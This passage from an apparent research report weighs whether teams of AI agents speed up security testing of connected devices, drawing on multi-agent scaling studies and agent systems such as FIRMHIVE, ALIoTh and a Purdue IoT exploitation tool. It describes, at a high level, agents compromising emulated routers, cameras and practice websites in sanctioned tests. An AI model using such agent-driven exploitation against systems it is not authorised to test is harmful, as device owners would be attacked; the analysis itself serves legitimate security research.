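If the tester in the invented job had to spend ten hours preparing the system for each platform, the job would take 80 hours in sequence and 62 with one agent per platform, and the speed-up would fall from 1.8 to 1.3. If preparation for the first platform worked for all four, the times would be 50 and 32 hours, a speed-up of about 1.6. A manufacturer that makes ten similar cameras is therefore much better placed to use many agents than a laboratory that receives a different kind of product every week.

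Of these limits, the validation queue has the best data, because Forescout's 80 hours come from an actual project, although they mix human and machine time. It may also be the easiest limit to relax for ordinary software. If agents can validate flaws in such software without human help, as Lbath and colleagues conclude, adding agents could shorten validation as well as analysis. This doesn't apply to flaws that someone has to confirm on the hardware.

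### When do several agents do better than one?

The best evidence on how agents work together comes from outside security testing. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system combined their answers. The others had a coordinating agent, a debate among equals, or both. Teams and single agents had the same total budget of steps, so a team could not do better just by doing more work.

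Teams did far better than a single agent on financial analysis. A single agent scored 34.9% on average, and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. The single agent had to research news, company filings and other material in turn, and it covered none of them in depth. A team could research several at once.

Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in the game *Minecraft*. Making an object in the game takes a few steps in a fixed order. When a coordinator split the job among three agents, one looked up the recipe, one checked the available materials and one made the object. Only the third agent was needed, because any agent could look up the recipe instantly and see the materials for itself.

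A device assessment contains both kinds of work. Desk analysis resembles the financial task because one agent can search for stored passwords while another follows data through a program. FIRMHIVE's branching agents divide a firmware image similarly. Reproducing a known flaw is closer to the planning task. He and colleagues describe its steps as "strictly sequential", so an early failure blocks everything after it. For example, extra agents cannot help unpack a firmware image until the first agent has found it.

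Of the six task sets, the closest to device testing is a collection of command-line jobs that includes some security tasks. Agents working separately did 2% better on it than a single agent, and teams with a coordinator did 19% worse. The researchers used only 20 of its tasks, so these figures are rough.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone. If that holds, better models leave less for a team to add, and models have improved considerably since this experiment. The threshold isn't a firm rule, though. On a set of office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9%, and a team that debated still raised this to 66.4%. Teams did badly at the planning game, but it is both sequential and above the threshold, so it's unclear which of the two was the cause. The researchers' statistical model explains only a little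 over a third of the variation in scores, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of new cases.

Coordination took a lot of effort. By the paper's measure, the overhead relative to a single agent was 58% for separate agents, 285% for teams with a coordinator and 515% for teams with a coordinator and discussion among members. The coordinator caught some mistakes. The researchers estimate that errors caused 17.2 times as much extra work among separate agents as with a single agent, but only 4.4 times as much with a coordinator. The effect on results was smaller, since the share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

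None of these results shows a speed-up. Kim and colleagues measured success at a fixed budget, but a testing firm might pay for twice the computing to finish in half the time. Kim and colleagues' results are most useful for deciding which parts of an assessment to divide among agents.

### How many agents are too many?

Several experiments found that extra agents helped at first and then helped less or did harm. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes this pattern in web development. Each agent became more efficient as the team started to grow, but coordination overhead later reduced the gains. The title refers to a 1975 book in which the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The paper proposes a "Surgical Team Model", based on Brooks's idea of small teams in which one person does the central work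 and the others support them. The results suggest that a fixed structure like this can limit coordination overhead as a team grows.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in exam scores. On abstract algebra questions, two agents scored 61%, four scored 73% and eight scored 65%. The pattern remained when the researchers fixed the length of the text the model had to handle, so they attribute it to coordination rather than the length of the discussion. The evidence that teams of about four work best is thin. The published percentages are consistent with a 51-question test, on which the drop from four agents to eight would be four questions. On college physics, three agents did as well as six.

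A larger team can also get more done while wasting more effort. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 agents to 20 increased the number of completed tasks for most models but lowered the efficiency of nearly every model. Efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini, probably because agents with more partners struggled to answer requests and hand in finished work on time. A firm in a hurry might accept that loss, since extra model fees are often cheaper than a specialist's time.

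The hardest case is when each agent holds only part of the information. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested groups of two to 100 agents that had to exchange messages to solve a problem. In groups of five or ten, each agent could keep track of all the others. In groups of 50 or 100, the agents needed a hierarchy or had to choose carefully which others to message, and the models tested mostly could not do this. The researchers ran each arrangement only once, so the exact point at which groups fail is uncertain.

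FIRMHIVE used a median of 248 agents per firmware image, but those agents didn't have to keep track of one another. Similarly, an agent reading a camera's firmware seldom needs to know what another has found in an industrial controller. Four agents on four platforms should therefore lose much less to coordination than four agents on one.

Bajaj and colleagues used an agent to assess firmware. It ran out of room for everything it had read, and it did not always keep its notes up to date or consistent. The researchers had it set up specialist agents for parts of the firmware, such as Bluetooth and GPS, so that each only had to hold material about its own area. They report that this helped but give no measurements.

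Duplicated work is harder to notice. Ten copies of the same model may read the same code, make the same mistake and agree with one another, and a tester could take their agreement as confirmation. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many of a group's agents contribute independent evidence. The method uses a small trial to estimate two numbers. One of them, β, is positive if adding agents still brings new evidence, and about zero if the group has reached a ceiling and further agents only repeat what the others have found.

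Nobody seems to have estimated β for device testing. It may be above zero, at least for a few agents, since MJOLNIR's repeated runs on the same firmware code often found different issues. Extra agents could then improve recall even if they don't finish sooner.

### One agent for everything, or one for each target?

A firm could also give a single agent the whole list of products and let it decide where to spend its time. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security companies Wiz and Irregular, describes the nearest test of this, which used websites instead of devices. Each of the ten practice sites had a flaw modelled on a real incident. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nine of the ten when the researchers pointed them at one site at a time.

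The researchers then gave agents the domain that hosted all the sites and asked them to find vulnerabilities anywhere on it. Each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, and the agents no longer solved all nine. They jumped from site to site, checked for superficial problems and seldom followed a promising lead far enough, whereas a human tester had narrowed the search after seeing something interesting. Each success still cost only $1 to $10, so the missed flaws would matter more to most clients than the extra cost.

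This result favours giving each device its own agent. It doesn't show how a team of agents would have done with the wide scope, because a coordinator might have kept each agent on one site. The companies expect that better agent design or better models could remove the problem, and they ran their tests in the second half of 2025. They measured cost and success but not time.

A narrow assignment can fail too. When Wiz Research and Irregular investigated a real security incident, they gave an agent three locations on a server as starting points. It found nothing after about an hour and 500 tool calls. A human investigator then searched the server more widely and found the cause in about five minutes. The investigator had an advantage, having watched the agent fail and learned where not to look. Still, an agent that receives only a camera's settings page may never check for other ways into the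 camera, and adding nine agents with the same instructions wouldn't help.

The website tests also show that many agents can be useful for repeating attempts that often fail. On three of the nine solved sites, agents succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. If runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83% at a 30% success rate and 99% at a 60% rate. Five agents could make those attempts simultaneously on five copies of a website, but on a single camera they would have to take turns, and somebody would have to reset the camera after each attempt.

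### Do the designs for connected devices work in parallel?

Two recent designs use several agents to test different kinds of connected device, but neither comes with a measurement of the benefit.

*ALIoTh*, from the University of Calabria, describes a system in which a planning agent decides what to do and specialised agents do it. Another agent gathers public information about each device in an inventory that the client supplies. The paper claims "true parallelism" because each agent is a separate copy of a model and all of them run at the same time, whereas some systems have one model play all the roles in turn.

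Separate agents make parallel work possible but don't guarantee it. ALIoTh divides its specialist agents by phase of attack, and the phases on any one device depend on each other. For example, the agent that tries to gain higher permissions can't start until another has gained access. Substantial time savings would have to come from working on several devices at once, with one specialist testing the camera while another tests the smart plug.

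It isn't clear that the planner described in the paper can assess several kinds of device at once. It scores each possible action on its chance of success and potential impact, minus a penalty for the risk of disruption, and chooses the action with the highest score. If a line of attack fails, the planner may move on to another device. This is a sensible way to choose the next step, but it resembles one tester choosing from a list of options. The system could run several such steps at once, though the paper doesn't explain how the planner would choose them or stop them from interfering with each other.

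ALIoTh addresses some of the limits on parallel work. All agents can read a shared record of actions and results, which should reduce duplicated effort, and a safeguard can stop an action that might disrupt an important device. A person must approve high-impact operations such as changing firmware. This protects the hardware, but several agents could be left waiting for the same person in the middle of a test.

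ALIoTh's researchers could test the claim by running the system on their three devices one after another, then on all three together, and comparing the total times. Their published plan doesn't include that comparison, and the experiments have no published results yet. The paper leaves the question of how well the planner handles larger networks to future work.

In *Multi-agent, Multi-protocol IoT Exploitation And Trace Generation*, Bhatt and Reddy (2026) describe the Purdue University system whose agents took over emulated routers and cameras. A master agent keeps a shared record of the attack and passes work to specialist agents for finding devices, identifying services, testing web pages, handling device protocols and collecting evidence. In the poster's abstract, Bhatt and Reddy don't claim that the specialists work simultaneously, and they give no times or comparison with a single agent,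 so the abstract offers no evidence that working in parallel helps.

Both kinds of target are also consumer products that Bhatt and Reddy could run with the same emulation tool. Success on them is a useful step beyond a single product, but it doesn't show that the system could assess a microcontroller or an industrial controller without new preparation. The researchers report classifying how their agents became less autonomous on different interfaces, and those results could help show how much of the preparation carries over.

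The consumer-robot study comes closest to giving a figure for physical devices, but it only projects that three agents would take three hours in parallel instead of seven in sequence. The speed-up would be about 2.3 rather than three because the job lasts until the slowest robot has been assessed. The projection assumes that the operator who guided one agent could guide three at once without keeping any of them waiting.
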